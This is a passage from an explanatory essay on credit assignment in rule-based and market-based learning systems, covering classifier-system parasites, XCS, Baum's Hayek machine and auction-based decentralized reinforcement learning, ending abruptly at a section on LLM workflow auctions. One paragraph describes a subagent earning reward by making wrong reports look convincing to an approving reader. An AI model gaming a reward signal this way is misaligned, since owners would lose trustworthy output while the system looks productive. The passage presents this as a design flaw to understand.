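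Holland argued that the parasite will go broke. It pays a bid whenever it acts, and it often collects nothing because the robot is not beside the food. If its strength is 200 and it bids one tenth each time, seven such failures reduce its strength to about 96, and eventually it cannot compete.

The argument holds if other rules bid more. The parasite keeps some strength, because the robot will sometimes be beside the food by chance. If the pick-up rule has a strength of 600 and pays 60, and the robot is in the right place one time in five, the parasite earns 12 per attempt on average and settles at a strength of 120. It loses to any useful rule that matches the same messages, but it could persist where no better rule exists.

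The case is harder if the stage-setter and the parasite act at the same time. Holland called this case more interesting but left it out of his illustration. Under his payment rule, the two suppliers split the 60 equally. The robot is in the right place every time, so the parasite always gets its 30, and both suppliers settle at a strength of 300.

The parasite contributes nothing, since the robot would get the food without it. It also makes the stage-setter look half as valuable as it is, with a strength of 300 instead of 600. Suppose a rival to the stage-setter would take the robot to a smaller portion of food worth 40, and so settles at a strength of 400. It would have lost to the stage-setter at 600, but it beats the stage-setter at 300, and the owner now gets 40 instead of 60. The parasite then loses its income too, but if only the highest bidder moves the robot, the stage-setter never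 acts again and cannot earn back its strength.

The genetic algorithm can make this worse by copying the parasite. With three parasites, the stage-setter would receive only 15 of each 60. Outside rewards have the same weakness, because a rule that happens to be active when the reward arrives gets the same share as the rule that earned it. Baum later cited this sharing as a central reason for the poor results of classifier systems.

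### High strength on the way to a loss

A rule can receive undeserved credit without being a parasite. Holland reasoned that a rule is likely to be profitable only if its usual customers are, so that profit ultimately depends on the outside reward. But Grefenstette showed that a customer can earn its money somewhere else.

In his small test, a program starts at random in one of two positions and makes three moves. From the first position, its rules lead to a large win worth 1,000. From the second, it has to choose between rule R5, which leads to a small win worth 300, and rule R4, which leads to a loss worth nothing. Rule R6 makes the last move on the way to both the large win and the loss, because its condition matches both situations.

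R6 earns 1,000 in one situation and nothing in the other, but it pays its supplier one tenth of its strength in both. R4 therefore receives large payments for leading the program to a loss, and the money comes from the wins. After 1,000 games, R4 had a strength of 644 and R5 only 300. The program picked rules with probability proportional to their bids, so it would then choose the losing move about two times out of three. R4's contribution is negative, because the program would do better without it.

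Grefenstette compared the bucket brigade with a profit-sharing plan. When an outside reward arrives, the program collects one bid from every rule that has acted since the previous reward, then pays each of them the same fraction of the new reward. Suppose each rule bids a tenth of its strength and receives a tenth of the reward. A rule with a strength of 100 that helps earn a reward of 500 pays 10 and receives 50, so its strength rises to 140. With further rewards of 500, its strength keeps moving towards 500.

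Under profit sharing, R4's strength fell to 4 and the program learned to avoid it. The average reward was 628, compared with 526 for the bucket brigade and a maximum of 650. Unlike the bucket brigade, profit sharing requires the program to remember which rules acted and decide where one episode ends and another begins, and it assumes a single chain of rules. It may therefore not work well when many rules act in parallel.

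A larger test had 288 states and needed eight decisions before each reward. The best possible average reward was 1,000, and random moves earned 250. The bucket brigade reached 468 and profit sharing 632. Grefenstette warned that these figures depended on settings researchers had little experience tuning, and he averaged only five runs of each system.

His own system, RUDI, reached 943. It used profit sharing to choose between rules and scored whole sets of rules by their results on 20 tasks, so payments among a set's own rules could not raise its score. RUDI used the bucket brigade only to identify rules that work together, so that it could pass them on as a group. Under the bucket brigade, rules that fire in the same chain settle at similar strengths.

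### Long chains in practice

In 1989, Stewart Wilson and Goldberg published a critical review of classifier systems. *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (Cliff and Ross, 1995) quotes its finding that long chains were fragile as well as slow, and that early rules tended to stay weaker than late ones no matter how often the sequence ran.

Their two reasons were that chance events at each step make an early rule less likely than a late one to lead to a reward, and that late rules receive payments more often because many sequences usually lead into them.

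To calculate the first effect for the chain of A, B and C, suppose each step leads to the next only nine times in ten. C still settles at 600, but B settles at 540 and A at 486. In a chain of fourteen rules, the first would settle at about 150 and could then lose to any rule with a modest but dependable income. In *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, Liepins et al. (1989) questioned whether the bucket brigade was adequate. In limited experiments on simple mazes, they got better results from a hybrid that combined it with backwards averaging and with joining rules into larger units.

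Wilson published a simpler design in 1994, five years after the review. He called it ZCS, for zeroth-level classifier system. ZCS has no message list and no bidding. The program groups all the matching rules that recommend the same action and picks one group, with a probability proportional to its total strength. Payments then pass between groups. If S is the total strength of the chosen group and S′ that of the next group, the update is

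S ← S + β × (R + γ × S′ − S)

where R is the outside reward, β sets the speed of learning and γ is a discount, a number below 1 that shrinks each payment on its way back. The members of a group share its income equally. Matching rules that recommended other actions pay a small tax. With γ at 0.71, the value Wilson used, 29 per cent of every payment disappears, which favours short routes to the reward.

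Bull points out that the payments in Holland's system and in ZCS are forms of temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a program corrects each forecast by comparing it with the next one. The trouble came from using strength to decide which rules to copy and delete, not from the learning method, which is sound.

Cliff and Ross rebuilt ZCS and reproduced Wilson's results on two small grid worlds, where a simulated creature looks for food among trees. They then tested it on a single winding path with food at one end, which they expected to be easy because each cell had only one correct move. ZCS learned the six-cell path well. With nine cells, its performance occasionally became much worse for a while, and with more than eleven, it sometimes did worse than moving at random. On one run with 13 cells, it did worse than chance for about 500 trials after it had found a nearly perfect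 set of rules.

They traced the collapses to two causes that reinforce each other. The creature starts each trial in a random cell and must walk through every cell between there and the food, so on a path of 14 cells it visits the cell nearest the food 14 times as often as the farthest. Because of the discount, rules for the nearest cell also receive about 85 times as much reward as rules for the farthest. Rules near the food become strong and multiply, and in a population of 400 their offspring push out the weak rules for distant cells. When the last rule for a distant cell disappears, the program invents a new one at random, with a one-in-eight chance of being right. If it is wrong, the creature repeats the bad move until the rule loses enough strength for the program to try again.

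The other cause is overgeneral rules, which match several situations that need different actions. One cell near the food required a move south, and another farther along the path looked almost the same but required a move north. A rule with # signs in the positions that differed matched both cells and recommended south in both. It earned a high income near the food, and the resulting strength let it outweigh the correct but weaker rules farther away.

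To isolate the effect, Cliff and Ross trained ZCS on a path of four cells and then examined its recommendations on a path of 18. Rules that had never been tried in the new cells recommended wrong moves in eight of them. Similar failures occurred in a world without a grid, where the creature moved in small, slightly random steps.

Like Grefenstette's R6, an overgeneral rule has a high average income even though it does harm in some situations. Neither ZCS nor the bucket brigade penalises a rule for erratic income, as long as the total is large enough.

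### Survival by accuracy

In 1995 Wilson introduced XCS, which made a rule's chance of breeding depend on how accurately it predicts its payoff, whatever the size of that payoff.

Each rule keeps three numbers: a predicted payoff p, an average error ε and a fitness F. Bull lists the steps that follow when a group of rules acts and the payoff P arrives:

1. The program moves each rule's error towards the gap between P and p.
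2. It moves p towards P.
3. It gives the rule an accuracy of 1 if its error is below a threshold ε<sub>0</sub>, and otherwise an accuracy of α × (ε<sub>0</sub>/ε)<sup>ν</sup>, which falls quickly as the error grows.
4. It divides this accuracy by the total for the group and moves F towards the result.

Suppose an overgeneral rule earns 1,000 half the time and nothing the other half, while a specific rule always earns 100. The overgeneral rule has the higher average income, 500 against 100. In XCS, its prediction is 500, which is wrong by 500 every time. With an error threshold of 10, α at 0.1 and ν at 2, its accuracy is 0.00004 and the specific rule's is 1, so the overgeneral rule will hardly ever reproduce.

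XCS still uses payoffs to choose actions. For each possible action, it averages the payoff predictions of the matching rules, weighted by fitness, and it usually picks the action with the highest prediction. It also passes the highest prediction, after a discount, back to the rules that acted on the previous step. XCS therefore keeps the bucket brigade's backward flow of value but doesn't use it to choose which rules to copy.

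It also changes which rules compete. Parents come from a single group of rules that match the same situation and recommend the same action, so a rule in a distant cell can breed without out-earning one beside the food. When the program deletes rules, it takes more from crowded groups, which spreads the population more evenly across situations.

*Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems* (Bull, 2014) explains why these systems do not fill up with very narrow rules, which accuracy alone might favour. A general rule matches more situations and gets more chances to breed, so among equally accurate rules the most general one spreads. A rule that becomes too general gets even more chances but loses accuracy.

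XCS also keeps rules that earn nothing. In one common test, the program receives a string of 20 digits and must report the digit at the position that the first four digits indicate. It earns 1,000 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best set of rules includes some that recommend the wrong answer and correctly predict a payoff of 0. These rules would go bankrupt in a market, but XCS uses them to avoid wrong answers.

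XCS and its descendants have solved several standard test problems optimally, and researchers have applied them widely, especially in data mining. These systems still have trouble when some situations are much more common than others. Overgeneral rules can then dominate because the program updates and copies them mostly in the common cases, where they are right. In Bull's version of the 20-digit test, a conventional accuracy-based system could not learn the task reliably when one answer was four times as common as the other. A version in which each rule stored a prediction for every possible action handled the imbalance.

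The older design, ZCS, was also better than its early results suggested. Later experiments with different settings got optimal behaviour from it, even on the path where Cliff and Ross had seen it collapse, though Bull describes it as particularly sensitive to some of its parameters. Sharing income within a group can help, because a rich situation then stops attracting more rules once it is crowded. Ten rules that split a payoff of 1,000 receive 100 each, the same as one rule that takes a payoff of 100. Income can therefore work as a test of which rules survive, if the owner gets the settings right. The language-model economies of 2026 returned to this test.

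Judging rules by their accuracy doesn't protect against Holland's harder parasite either. In a system with messages, a parasite that always acts alongside the stage-setter collects 30 every time. It could predict that payment perfectly, so a test of accuracy would rate it as highly as the rule that moves the robot. XCS avoids this parasite because it has no messages for the parasite to send.

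## Ownership and conserved money: Baum's Hayek machine

The parasite in Holland's harder case can take half of another rule's payment because several rules act at once and none has a clear claim to the money that follows. Eric Baum, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, thought such failures came from a lack of property rights. In his Hayek machine, only one subagent acts at a time, and it must first buy the right to act from the subagent that acted before it.

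Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) described the first version of the Hayek machine, and three more followed. Baum and Durdanovic's *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) gives a full account of the third, Hayek3.

### One holder at a time

The machine treats the current state of a puzzle as a single piece of property, called the world. Each subagent is a small program with its own wealth. On every new puzzle, the machine runs a series of first-price auctions:

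1. Each subagent runs its program on a copy of the world and estimates what the resulting position is worth.
2. It bids that estimate, or its whole wealth if the estimate is higher.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction. The winner of the opening auction has no predecessor, so its payment leaves the machine.
4. The winner carries out its actions on the real puzzle and collects any reward they bring.
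5. The next auction begins, and the winner receives the next winning bid.

A subagent profits when the next winning bid plus any reward is more than it paid for the world. The current owner can also keep the world by winning again, in which case it pays itself. Qi and colleagues use the same payment rule.

Hayek3 solved some of the puzzles in Rush Hour, a commercial game in which the player slides cars around a six-by-six grid until a marked car can leave. In one solution, four subagents won five auctions:

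| Auction | Winner | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No. 1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | No. 1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | No. 1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 | No. 1198 | 13.74 | 13.85 | 0.11 |
| 5 | No. 1198 | 13.85 | 13.00 (reward) | −0.85 |

The gains add up to 6.25, the reward of 13 minus the opening payment of 6.75, because the payments in between cancel out. No. 1198 slightly overestimated the final position and lost 0.74, but it made money on other puzzles.

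Wealth also determines which subagents have offspring. In runs with rewards of up to 200 credits, each new subagent started with 200, enough to make any sensible bid. A subagent with more than ten times the starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself and pays the copy's starting capital from its own balance. In return it receives a tenth of the copy's profits and a small fixed sum. If the copy's wealth falls below its starting capital, the machine removes it and returns its remaining credits to the parent, so a copy that pays 30 credits for a worthless position costs its parent only 30.

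Each subagent also pays a tax of one millionth of a credit for every instruction it runs, which discourages slow programs.

The population begins with one hand-written subagent, Seed, which has no money and creates random programs. Starting capital is zero at first, so these programs can multiply freely. Once one happens to solve a one-block puzzle and earns a reward, the machine raises the starting capital, and subagents must then earn money before they can have offspring.

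### Why a newcomer should have to add value

Baum and Durdanovic based the design on four conditions, partly drawn from Miller and Drexler:

- **Ownership:** some subagent owns everything. The auction sells the whole world to one subagent, which alone can act on it, sell it or collect its reward.
- **Consent:** trades are voluntary. A holder can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing.
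- **Conservation of money:** what one subagent pays, another receives.
- **Profitable trades:** subagents accept only trades that leave them better off.

If all four hold, they argued, a new subagent can earn money only by increasing the total payment from outside. The arithmetic is short. Let R be the outside reward for a puzzle and b<sub>1</sub> to b<sub>n</sub> the winning bids in order. The first winner gains b<sub>2</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>, the second gains b<sub>3</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>, and the last gains R − b<sub>n</sub>. Added together, the gains come to

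R − b<sub>1</sub>

If a newcomer gains 5 credits and nobody else loses any, the total rises by 5, so the extra money must have come from outside.

The condition that nobody else loses is hard to meet, because a newcomer needs the consent of its trading partners but not of its rivals. Suppose a drafter in the research assistant buys unfinished reports for 40 and earns 60 from them, a profit of 20. A copy of the drafter does identical work but bids 45. The copy now makes a profit of 15, the previous holder receives 5 more, and the original drafter loses its profit of 20, while the owner's reports are no better.

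Competition limits this kind of gain. Once rivals have bid the price up to 60, another copy earns nothing, so a newcomer has to do better work to profit. Baum's own 1996 claim, that new subagents can enter if and only if they have a greater expected payoff than their direct competitors, is narrower and avoids the problem.

The condition on profitable trades matters most because the machine does not enforce it. Its code guarantees ownership, consent and conservation, but does not make a randomly written program bid sensibly. Baum and Durdanovic hoped that other subagents would exploit reckless bidders until those bidders went broke, leaving a population that bids within its means. Meanwhile, a subagent can profit from other subagents' mistakes without adding to the outside reward. Mutation also keeps producing new reckless bidders with capital from rich parents, so some of this income will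 always be available.

Baum also developed the argument in a 1998 paper, *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence*. According to the abstract, part of which a discussion group reproduced (Emergent Epistemology Salon, 2007), the paper proves a result analogous to the first theorem of welfare economics. That theorem states that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one participant better off without making another worse off.

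The theorem measures efficiency by what the participants want. In the Hayek machine, subagents survive by earning credit, and credit enters only as outside reward, so the machine pursues that reward even if it doesn't match what the owner intended. If the owner pays 100 for every report that a reader approves, a newcomer that makes wrong reports look convincing will bring in more outside payment. That newcomer meets all four conditions and deserves its profit under the market's rules.

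### Several subagents, one reward

Baum and Durdanovic used the tragedy of the commons to explain what goes wrong without ownership. When many farmers share a pasture, each gains from adding another cow, but all of them share the damage. Classifier systems have the same problem because their rules share rewards, so a rule can profit even if it made the result worse.

For example, two useful subagents earn a reward of 10 and take 5 each. A third joins and gets in their way, which lowers the reward to 9, and each of the three receives 3. The third subagent's contribution is −1 and its income is 3, so its capture is 4, which is the total the other two have lost.

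Selection then makes things worse, because the third subagent is profitable and more like it will follow. If each new one lowers the total reward by another credit, a fourth receives 2 credits and a fifth receives 1.40. Newcomers keep making a profit until eleven subagents share a single credit. If acting costs each subagent 1 credit, the group stops growing at six, when each receives 1 credit and costs use up the whole reward.

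In the Hayek machine, the third subagent would have to win an auction before it could act. The useful subagent that finishes the job can earn 10 from the world, so it can bid up to 10 for the right to act. The third subagent would earn only 9, so it would lose money by bidding enough to win.

The drawback is that only the subagent holding the world may act, so the research assistant could not search for documents and check calculations at the same time. Baum and Durdanovic imagined an economy in which subagents would also buy and sell information, but they had not worked out how to build one. Their auctions also depend on subagents testing their actions on a copy of the world. This is easy with a puzzle, but the research assistant cannot test an email to a client this way.

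### What the machines solved

Most of the experiments used Blocks World, an old test problem in artificial intelligence. This version has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first is a template that the machine cannot touch, and the other three hold the same colours in a jumble. The machine has to copy the template onto the second stack, one block at a time, and then declare that it is done. It earns one credit per block in the template, but only if the copy is complete.

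The team began with one-block templates and increased the height as the success rate rose. Hayek3 could also use a hand-written function, NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy already match the template. After a few hundred thousand puzzles it solved nearly all problems with 100-block templates. Its best run solved almost 90 per cent of problems with 200-block templates and three colours. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium II, and the trained machine could solve a new 200-block problem in a few seconds.

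Hundreds of subagents acted in sequence on the larger problems, and three kinds had evolved. Cleaners removed wrong blocks from the copy, stackers added correct ones, and closers declared the job finished. Almost all of them bid according to the formula

bid = A × NumCorrect + B

where each subagent has its own A and B, and NumCorrect is the count after its proposed action. The following example uses a ten-block template and sets A at 0.9 for all three kinds, with B at 1 for the cleaner, 0 for the stacker and 0.5 for the closer.

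| Position | Cleaner's bid | Stacker's bid | Closer's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct block with five wrong ones on top | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| One correct block with nothing on top | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| All ten blocks correct | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9.5 |

In the first position, the cleaner can remove the wrong blocks without lowering the count, and its higher B wins the auction. In the second, a stacker that can add two correct blocks wins by bidding for a count of three. In the third, the cleaner and the stacker can only damage a finished copy, so the closer wins, paying 9.50 and collecting 10. The prices alone put the steps in the right order, though no subagent contains the whole plan.

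The best competing method Baum and Durdanovic tried was a neural network trained by temporal-difference learning. It solved problems of up to about eight blocks with NumCorrect and four without it, although they had made its version of the task easier. Genetic programming, which evolves complete programs by mutation and recombination, reached four or five blocks. Without NumCorrect, Hayek3 learned an approximate substitute and solved problems of about 50 blocks. When Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that chooses randomly between two pieces of code, Hayek3 discovered the exact NumCorrect function, but it became perhaps 100 times slower and had reached only 20 blocks after a week.

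These comparisons are limited because Baum and Durdanovic ran the competing methods themselves, and training runs of their own machine varied widely. They also compared it only with other programs that learn. A conventional planning program had already solved a related 100-block problem in 11 minutes, though it was given the goal and started with every block on the table.

The machine did less well on the Rubik's cube. When it earned a reward for each small cube it put in place in a fixed order, it learned to place about ten of them, half of the twenty that can move relative to the centres. It then stopped improving, because further progress required longer sequences of moves that would not undo earlier work, and random mutation was very unlikely to find them. In another experiment, the reward was the number of correctly coloured squares. The machine typically increased that number by about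 20 out of 54, which would have been of little use to an owner who wanted solved cubes.

Hayek3 solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in the Rush Hour set across all its runs. A typical run could solve about five, and the best nine. Genetic programming solved none of the original puzzles, only easier versions with some cars removed.

Baum and Durdanovic also tried to make the machine learn to create good subagents. Some subagents specialised in writing or modifying others and earned a share of their creations' profits. After a week the machine did 30 to 50 per cent better than a control version that threw away these creations and used random mutations instead. But the specialists used so much computing time that the machine did no better overall than the simpler design.

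### Breaking the rules on purpose

The most useful experiments for judging the argument are those in which Baum and Durdanovic broke one of their own conditions.

When a rule let the machine create money, the subagents learned to exploit that rule and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. This happened when the team gave new subagents money from outside the economy, and more than once when programming errors created money.

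If every newcomer receives 200 credits from outside the system, one with a badly written program may pay 150 for a position worth 10. The seller gets 140 credits more than the position was worth, and the easiest way to get rich is to own the world when such a newcomer arrives. In Hayek3, the 200 credits come from the newcomer's parent. The sale still rewards the seller, but the gain comes out of the parent's money, which reduces the parent's ability to have more offspring.

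If money left the economy too fast, the economy collapsed into a population of essentially random programs. Even a small tax on instructions can cause this. If 1,000 subagents each run 1,000 instructions to prepare a bid, the tax of one millionth of a credit per instruction comes to 1 credit per auction. A puzzle that needs 20 auctions costs 20 credits, which a reward of 50 can cover. With a tax ten times higher, the puzzle would cost 200 credits, and no subagent could build up enough wealth to have offspring.

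In a third experiment, the team kept everything the same but chose each winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid. Wilson's ZCS selects its groups of rules in a similar way. The machine never solved problems larger than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on the Rubik's cube.

Baum and Durdanovic saw this as a violation of property rights, because a holder can no longer refuse to sell. If a holder values the world at 90 and bids 90 to keep it, while 100 other subagents bid 10 each, its chance of winning is only 90 in 1,090, or about 8 per cent. It will usually have to sell the world for 10.

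The result supports their view, but it could also come from the mistakes that random selection introduces, since a single bad step can ruin a plan with hundreds of steps, whoever receives the money. To separate the two effects, the team could have made a random winner pay the holder the highest bid instead of its own bid, so that the holder always received a fair price. The experiments with created and leaking money avoid this problem because they do not change how the winner is chosen.

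### Rising bids and speculative bubbles

Conserved money also rules out some useful programs. A subagent that earns no reward directly must sell the world for at least as much as it paid, or it will eventually go broke. So in a stable chain, each such subagent must on average be followed by one that bids at least as much.

People who write rules often give the highest bid to whatever should happen first. In a heating system, for example, a programmer might have the rule that checks for gas leaks bid 50 and the rule that lights the burner bid 20. The safety check would always go first, but it would lose 30 each time, because it pays 50 and receives only the burner's 20, and it would soon disappear. If the programmer raised the burner's bid to 60, the burner would win the first auction and light before the check. The programmer would have to rewrite the burner rule so that it can bid only after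 the check.

Baum pointed out this problem in 1996, and the economists Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig did so independently. The first Hayek machine used simple rules and suffered badly from the problem, solving large block puzzles only when it was also rewarded for partial progress. Hayek3 largely avoided it because its bids depend on the position, rising with NumCorrect as the copy grows.

Bids that adapt to recent prices can also create a speculative bubble, in which buyers pay more than a position will ever earn because they expect to resell it for even more. For example, three subagents, A, B and C, act in that order, and each raises its bid after a profitable resale. A pays 55, B pays A 62, and C pays B 65 and collects a reward of 60. C loses 5, while A gains 7 and B gains 3, so A and B have reason to bid higher next time. When C runs out of money and the next buyer offers only 50, B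 loses 12 on a position it bought for 62.

No money appears or disappears in this example, and every trade is voluntary, so ownership and conservation do not prevent the bubble. The example violates the condition that subagents make only profitable trades. A subagent cannot bid more than its wealth, which limits the bubble, but the limit is high because a subagent rich enough to have offspring holds more than ten times the largest reward. Removing subagents that lose money will eventually end the bubble, but by then A may have used its profits to produce copies of itself.

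### Tests by other researchers

The last version, Hayek4, used rules that rewrite strings of symbols, which can express any computation. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) reported in *An Artificial Economy of Post Production Systems* that it learned a general method for block puzzles of any size.

Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt Hayek4 in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001) and found it hard to reproduce. They allowed each subagent only one rule, paid a fixed reward of 100, and let subagents adjust their bids towards what they later received. When they gave the machine the five subagents that make up Baum and Durdanovic's general solution, it reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 puzzles. Starting from scratch, it typically got stuck at about five blocks and never found the general solution.

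The machine also progressed much more slowly when Kwee and colleagues started it with the five good subagents and let these have offspring. They suspected the cause was the rule that a new subagent bids 0.01 above the highest existing bid. The rule gives every new subagent a chance to act, but it also lets even a bad one interrupt a working solution. Baum and Durdanovic had seen a milder version of the problem. New subagents often caused failures during training, and the machine performed better when no more were created.

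Kwee and colleagues also questioned whether Baum was the first to conserve money. They pointed to a 1987 design by their co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which only outside rewards and consumption changed the total amount of credit. But that design did not fully protect property, and subagents could steal money from one another.

Their other experiment was a small maze with two starting points and one source of food. Two positions looked identical but required opposite moves, so the machine had to remember where it came from. The team gave it one bit of memory, which subagents could pay to change. After about 1,000 attempts, it could find the food from either starting point. The population had at times grown to 1,000 or more, but only eight subagents remained at the end, and a slightly more general rule in one of them would have made another unnecessary.

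All eight bid 100, the full value of the reward. Each now paid 100 and received 100, so none made a profit, as in a settled bucket brigade. But unlike strength in Holland's system, their wealth did not become equal. It ranged from about 104 to 951, with the differences left over from before prices settled. The poorest was the subagent that makes the final move to the food, which every successful route requires.

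## Auctions for the right to act, and when profit matches the goal

Baum observed in 1996 that the Hayek machine would perform best if every subagent bid what its action was worth to the whole machine, but he did not prove that subagents pursuing their own profits would bid that way. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that they can. Their proof requires an auction that charges the second-highest bid, subagents that care only about their current deal, and an exact clone of every subagent.

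### How resale prices carry value backwards

The proof treats a job as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with several steps. The process has a set of states, each with a choice of actions. An action brings a reward, which is negative if the action only costs money, and leads to another state. The next state may be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. In the Hayek machine, the state was the position of the blocks, and each subagent offered one way of changing it.

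Suppose the research assistant earns 1 credit for a correct answer. A memory subagent can answer at once for 0.02 and is right 70 per cent of the time, so running it is worth 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. A search subagent can instead spend 0.05 finding sources, which earn nothing until a writer uses them. Writer A costs 0.10 and is right 90 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.80. Writer B costs 0.05 and is right 75 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.70.

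Searching is therefore worth 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, because the best next step is to run writer A. This calculation is a Bellman backup, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value Q of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and max picks the best action there. The discount γ shrinks later rewards and is 1 in this example. If the next state is random, the formula uses the average. A planner that knows all these values would choose the search and then writer A, and gain 0.75 instead of 0.68.

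A market can reach the same choice without a planner. Writer A can pay up to 0.80 for a question that comes with sources. If the search subagent expects that price, it can pay up to 0.75 for the question without sources and outbid the memory subagent.

### Why truthful bids are an equilibrium

In a second-price auction, a bidder cannot gain by misstating its value. Suppose winning is worth 0.80 to writer A. If it bids 0.75, it pays the same price whenever it wins, but it misses a profitable deal when a rival bids 0.78. If it bids 0.90, the only difference is that it may win against a rival who bids 0.85 and lose money.

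In a chain of sales, however, what winning is worth to a subagent depends on what later subagents will bid. Chang and colleagues deal with this by working backwards. The last step has no resale, so each subagent's value is its reward, and truthful bidding is best. At the step before, each subagent can predict the resale price because the last bidders are truthful. Its value is its reward plus the best value at the next step, which is the Bellman equation. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start of the job.

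These bids form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no subagent can gain by changing only its own bid. If the job has a fixed maximum length, this is the only equilibrium left after bidders repeatedly rule out every bid that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

The argument depends on a payment rule that creates credit. The seller receives the highest bid, as the Bellman formula requires, but the buyer pays only the second-highest. Writer A could bid 5.00 and pay 0.70, yet the search subagent would receive 5.00, making searching look far more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, and they prevent it by giving every subagent a clone that performs the same action. A subagent and its clone value a state equally, so at the truthful equilibrium the two highest bids are the same. The seller then receives exactly what the winner pays, and the platform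 that runs the auction adds no credit.

Clones also help subagents learn sensible bids. Suppose two subagents without clones value a state at 1 and 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays the second's bid of 0 and gains 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid, even though the second should be the one acting. Chang and colleagues let each clone share its original's bidding network. The first subagent and its clone would then both bid around 100, and whichever won would lose about 99, which teaches them to bid less.

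### One sale under three rules

Without clones, the choice of payment rule matters. Chang and colleagues tested the second-price rule, a credit-conserving version of it in which the seller receives only what the buyer pays, and the first-price rule of the bucket brigade. Suppose the search subagent sells a question with sources to writers A and B, who value it at 0.80 and 0.70. In the first-price auction, writer A bids 0.71, just enough to win. The second half of the table shows the same sale without writer B.

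| Rule | Bidders' values | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Credit-conserving | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| First-price | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Second-price | 0.80 only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Credit-conserving | 0.80 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First-price | 0.80 only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Even with two writers, the rules that conserve credit lead to a worse decision. After its cost of 0.05, the search subagent expects to earn 0.65 under the credit-conserving rule and 0.66 under the first-price rule. The memory subagent wins because it can bid up to 0.68, so the owner gets 0.68 instead of 0.75. Adding a clone of writer A would fix this under either rule by raising the price to 0.80.

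If the writer is the only buyer, a situation called monopsony, the search subagent would get almost nothing for its results and lose money on every sale unless the platform pays.

The second-price rule comes closest to paying each subagent its contribution. Once the sources exist, the system can gain 0.80 with writer A and 0.70 without it, and the difference equals writer A's profit of 0.10. But without writer A, the assistant would have answered from memory for a gain of 0.68 instead of searching, so writer A's contribution to the whole job is 0.07 and its capture is 0.03. There is no such discrepancy with exact clones, because a subagent with a clone contributes nothing by itself and earns nothing.

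### What the learned bids looked like

Chang and colleagues then tested whether subagents could learn these values from experience. Each subagent drew its bid at random from a range produced by its own small neural network. The team trained the networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

In a task with one decision and four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, subagents with clones learned bids closest to the true values. A second task used a row of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the far end. One subagent moved right and another moved left. Without clones, bids under both credit-conserving rules fell close to zero, as they would in a monopsony. Under the second-price rule, bids came close to the true values, but the subagent that moved left outbid the one that moved right. This happened even with clones, because bids drawn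 at random are rarely identical, so the platform still added credit. Subagents with clones under the credit-conserving rule bid most accurately and learned fastest.

Another task shows that honest bids and conserved credit are not enough. There are two positions, X and Y, and two subagents, J and K:

- At X, J earns 0.5 and moves to Y, while K earns 0.3 and stays at X.
- At Y, K earns 0.5 and moves back to X, while J falls into a trap with endless losses.

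The best plan is to alternate between X and Y, which earns 0.5 a step. But at Y only K bids above 0, so J, which is paid the second-highest bid, receives nothing for moving the system to Y. J therefore values its move at only 0.5. K can stay at X, collect 0.3 and resell X for J's bid of 0.5, so it bids 0.8 and wins every time. The system stays at X and earns 0.3 a step. With clones, the bids for Y rise and the system learns a better plan.

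The method also worked on larger tasks. In one, the subagents had to rotate and shift images of handwritten digits until a fixed program could recognise them, and they succeeded about 93 per cent of the time. In another, three subagents with ready-made navigation skills adapted faster than a single network when the researchers moved the reward from a green goal to a blue one. Both results are averages over only three runs.

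### Markets with rivals instead of clones

Ian Gemp and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, pointed out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that an agent has no reason to bid against its own clone. If the two highest bids are equal, the winner pays everything the win is worth to it and makes no profit. It could do as well by staying out, with less risk. The owner of a profitable agent would therefore not copy it and would try to stop others from doing so.

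These objections matter most in a market with many owners. Someone who owns all the subagents can copy them and require the copies to bid. But when profits are zero, as under Drexler and Miller's cost-only prices, the owner cannot tell from earnings which subagents are worth keeping.

Gemp and colleagues therefore replaced clones with rivals that do the same kind of work at different costs or with different skill. When rivals' values differ, a subagent can profit from bid shading, which means bidding below its true value. Suppose a subagent values a state at 0.80 and expects the best rival bid to be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.80 with equal probability. If it bids 0.80, it never makes a profit. Its best bid is 0.65, which wins half the time and gains 0.15 when it wins, for an average of 0.075. This hurts the owner because a rival that values the state at only 0.70 sometimes wins with a bid of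 0.68.

#### The translation chain

The team first tested the extremes in a simulated translation network. Each subagent translated from one language into another, and a completed delivery earned $1. Translating French directly into English cost 50 cents, but going through Spanish cost 2 cents in total.

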